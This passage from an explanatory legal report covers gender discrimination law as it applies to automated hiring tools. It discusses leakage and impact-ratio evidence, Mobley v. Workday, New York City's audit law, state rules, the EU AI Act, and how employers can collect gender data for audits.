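| Leakage test | Shows that the system could detect gender | May help to explain a gap but doesn't establish one |
| Impact ratio | Supports a claim but rarely proves it alone | Usually the starting point |
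| Evidence that scores predict performance | Supports the employer's stated reason | The employer's main defence |

Leakage matters in court because companies often argue that their software never received the protected trait. Derek Mobley, the first plaintiff in the Workday case, had listed a degree from a historically Black college and his graduation year, 1995. The *Mobley v. Workday* court found it plausible that the tools could infer from these details that he was Black and over 40. A leakage test could measure whether an application reveals such traits, instead of leaving the court to judge what is plausible. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, expects many more claims that software used traits an applicant never stated.

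### Blind but unlawful

The program that screened bookkeepers received no names, but it rejected anyone with a career gap of more than a year and shortlisted 60 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance, and the rule responsible is easy to identify. In an American court, the employer would have to justify the rule. If it did, a woman could still argue that a short bookkeeping test would choose staff equally well and reject fewer women. In Europe, the employer would have to show that the rule was appropriate and necessary, which would be difficult if it had never checked whether people with long career gaps were worse bookkeepers.

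Blinding would help the employer against a claim that someone rejected a woman because of her name. It would not justify the career-gap rule.

### Corrections that use gender

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of sex. The ban applies whichever sex benefits. It rules out the separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues preferred, at least if a screening score counts as an employment test. An employer using the bookkeeping model that interpreted career gaps by gender would also face a disparate-treatment claim, even though the model found more good candidates.

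Methods that use gender only during training are harder to classify. Adversarial training, for example, applies the same finished model to everyone, but the developer used gender to train it. The most relevant Supreme Court case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The court held that this was unlawful because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a claim. But the majority also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

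An employer that removes names because they don't help to predict performance is therefore much safer legally than one that sees too few women on a shortlist and retrains the model until more women appear. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than *Ricci*. It treats even a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if the change is meant to alter the racial balance, and it cites a 2011 appeals decision that applied *Ricci* to sex.

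European law is slightly more permissive. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed public employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are underrepresented, if they assess each candidate individually and the man can still be chosen on other grounds. A program that automatically added points to every woman's score would not meet these conditions.

### The four-fifths rule

The rule of thumb that an impact ratio should be at least 0.8 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio alone does not establish whether an employer broke the law, whether it is above or below 0.8.

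With few applicants, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates can easily fall below 0.8 by chance. But if an employer selects 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.90 and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The guidelines allow for both situations, and courts often rely on significance tests instead of the ratio.

The guidelines also have limited legal force. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, but according to its 2026 regulatory plan, it can make binding rules under that law only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

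The four-fifths rule may soon disappear from federal guidance. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions based on race. It did not discuss the four-fifths threshold. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would make a final decision in November 2026 to withdraw the guidelines, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Employers will need to check whether the withdrawal is final before citing the guidelines.

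### Federal policy on unequal effects

The June opinion would also make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. It treats aptitude tests, background checks and even blind auditions as job-related unless someone shows otherwise, and says an employer needs only a reasonable business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost. On this reading, the bookkeeping company might need only a plausible reason to think career gaps matter.

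The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim. The constitutional argument is mostly about race, and it may be weaker for gender because American courts review official distinctions by sex less strictly than those by race.

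For now, the main effect is on enforcement. Arnall Golden Gregory, in *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*, reports that the EEOC intends to prioritise disparate treatment and move away from disparate impact. The agency has also withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, so employers can no longer defend new programmes by saying that they relied on those guidelines in good faith (DirectEmployers, 2026). An employer that favours women to improve its impact ratio is therefore at greater legal risk than before. The EEOC is less likely to pursue an employer with a poor ratio, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

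### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells recruitment software that compares applications with job requirements. Mobley says he used it to apply for more than 100 jobs and never got past screening. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The 2024 ruling let his disparate-impact claims proceed. It held that a software company can be liable as an employer's agent if it takes over a traditional hiring task, such as rejecting candidates, but not if it only supplies a spreadsheet.

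The case against Workday began with claims of race, age and disability discrimination. The plaintiffs asked to add sex discrimination in November 2025, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In June 2026, the judge allowed claims under California law to continue, along with a claim that the software can use employment gaps as signs of illness. That claim concerns disability, but employment gaps are also a proxy for gender. Workday denies the allegations and told Reuters that its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). This defence relies on fairness through unawareness and does not answer the allegation about proxies.

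Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July 2026 that the court had refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims based on age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Workday asked the court to reject class actions that could cover millions of applicants and to break up an age claim that more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

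Workday argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weak evidence either way because employers reject most applicants with or without the feature. Comparing selection rates by group, with the feature on and off, would be much more informative.

### Audits in New York City

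New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

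The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 for women can comply by publishing that figure, although it might then face a discrimination claim. The law also doesn't require a leakage test, a swap test or any examination of language. The audit may combine data from several employers, which can hide opposite gaps in different jobs.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs qualifies. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum fine as $1,500 per violation per day. But when New York State's comptroller checked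 New York City's enforcement in 2025, auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

### State rules

California's rules come closest to covering gender leakage. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have applied explicitly to automated decision systems and to proxies, which they define as characteristics closely correlated with a protected trait. Courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the test was and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

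Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it in hiring decisions. An older Illinois law on AI video interviews requires some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity but not their gender. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

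Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 while politicians and companies argued over its content. The current statute is a more reliable guide for employers there than summaries of the 2024 version, which may be out of date.

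### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies hiring software as high-risk if it targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Developers of such systems must manage risks, document how the system works, make human oversight possible, and examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants when the system helps make decisions about them.

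The Act sets no impact ratio and doesn't mention leakage tests, though a leakage test would be a sensible way to examine training data for gender bias. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the date in the current amended text. Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers emotions in the workplace. The Commission's guidance extends this ban to recruitment, which affects video interview tools that score candidates' apparent enthusiasm or nervousness. The rules on direct and indirect discrimination apply regardless of the Act's timetable.

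### Getting gender data for a blind process

An employer can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing applicants' gender, which a blind process is designed to hide. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data didn't include it, according to Bot Mutiny. Software companies may not have the data either. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the court would not order Workday to produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to obtain them on demand. An employer should agree on access to data for audits before signing a contract.

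The usual solution is to collect gender but store it separately:

1. Give each application a random number.
2. Ask for gender on a separate, voluntary form, and explain that the answer is for monitoring.
3. Store the answers where recruiters and the screening system can't see them.
4. Let an auditor link the answers to decisions by number and report only group totals.

European data protection law treats gender as ordinary personal data, not as one of the *special categories*, such as ethnicity and health, that have stricter rules. An employer still needs a lawful basis to process gender data and should collect no more than it needs. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process special categories when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which helps with audits that cover both gender and ethnicity.

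Employers should send the form before they make the decision. Suppose an employer shortlists 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.50. If it sends the form afterwards, and everyone on the shortlist answers but only half of those rejected do, the measured rates will be 20 of 60 women and 40 of 70 men, a ratio of 0.58. Sending the form early avoids this distortion, though the people who answer may still differ from those who don't.

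Employers can infer gender from names instead of asking applicants, but regulators are wary of this. New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 does not allow auditors to use inferred demographic data. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office audited AI recruitment tools in 2024 and found that some inferred gender and ethnicity from names or applications, often without candidates' knowledge. It considered the inferred data too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Swap tests with invented applicants need no personal data, so an employer can begin with those while it collects applicants' own answers about their gender.

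American employers may soon have less reason to keep gender records. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 and related reports, in which employers describe the make-up of their workforce. These reports cover employees rather than applicants, and ending them would not stop anyone from collecting data voluntarily. But the reports can be useful evidence. The court ordered Workday to produce its own EEO-1 documents because Workday uses the same tools as its customers, and the figures could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

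Some employers avoid testing for bias because the results could help someone sue them. A ruling involving Workday offers some protection to employers that do test. Workday did not have to disclose its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. But this protection also means a company can advertise its testing without ever showing applicants the results.
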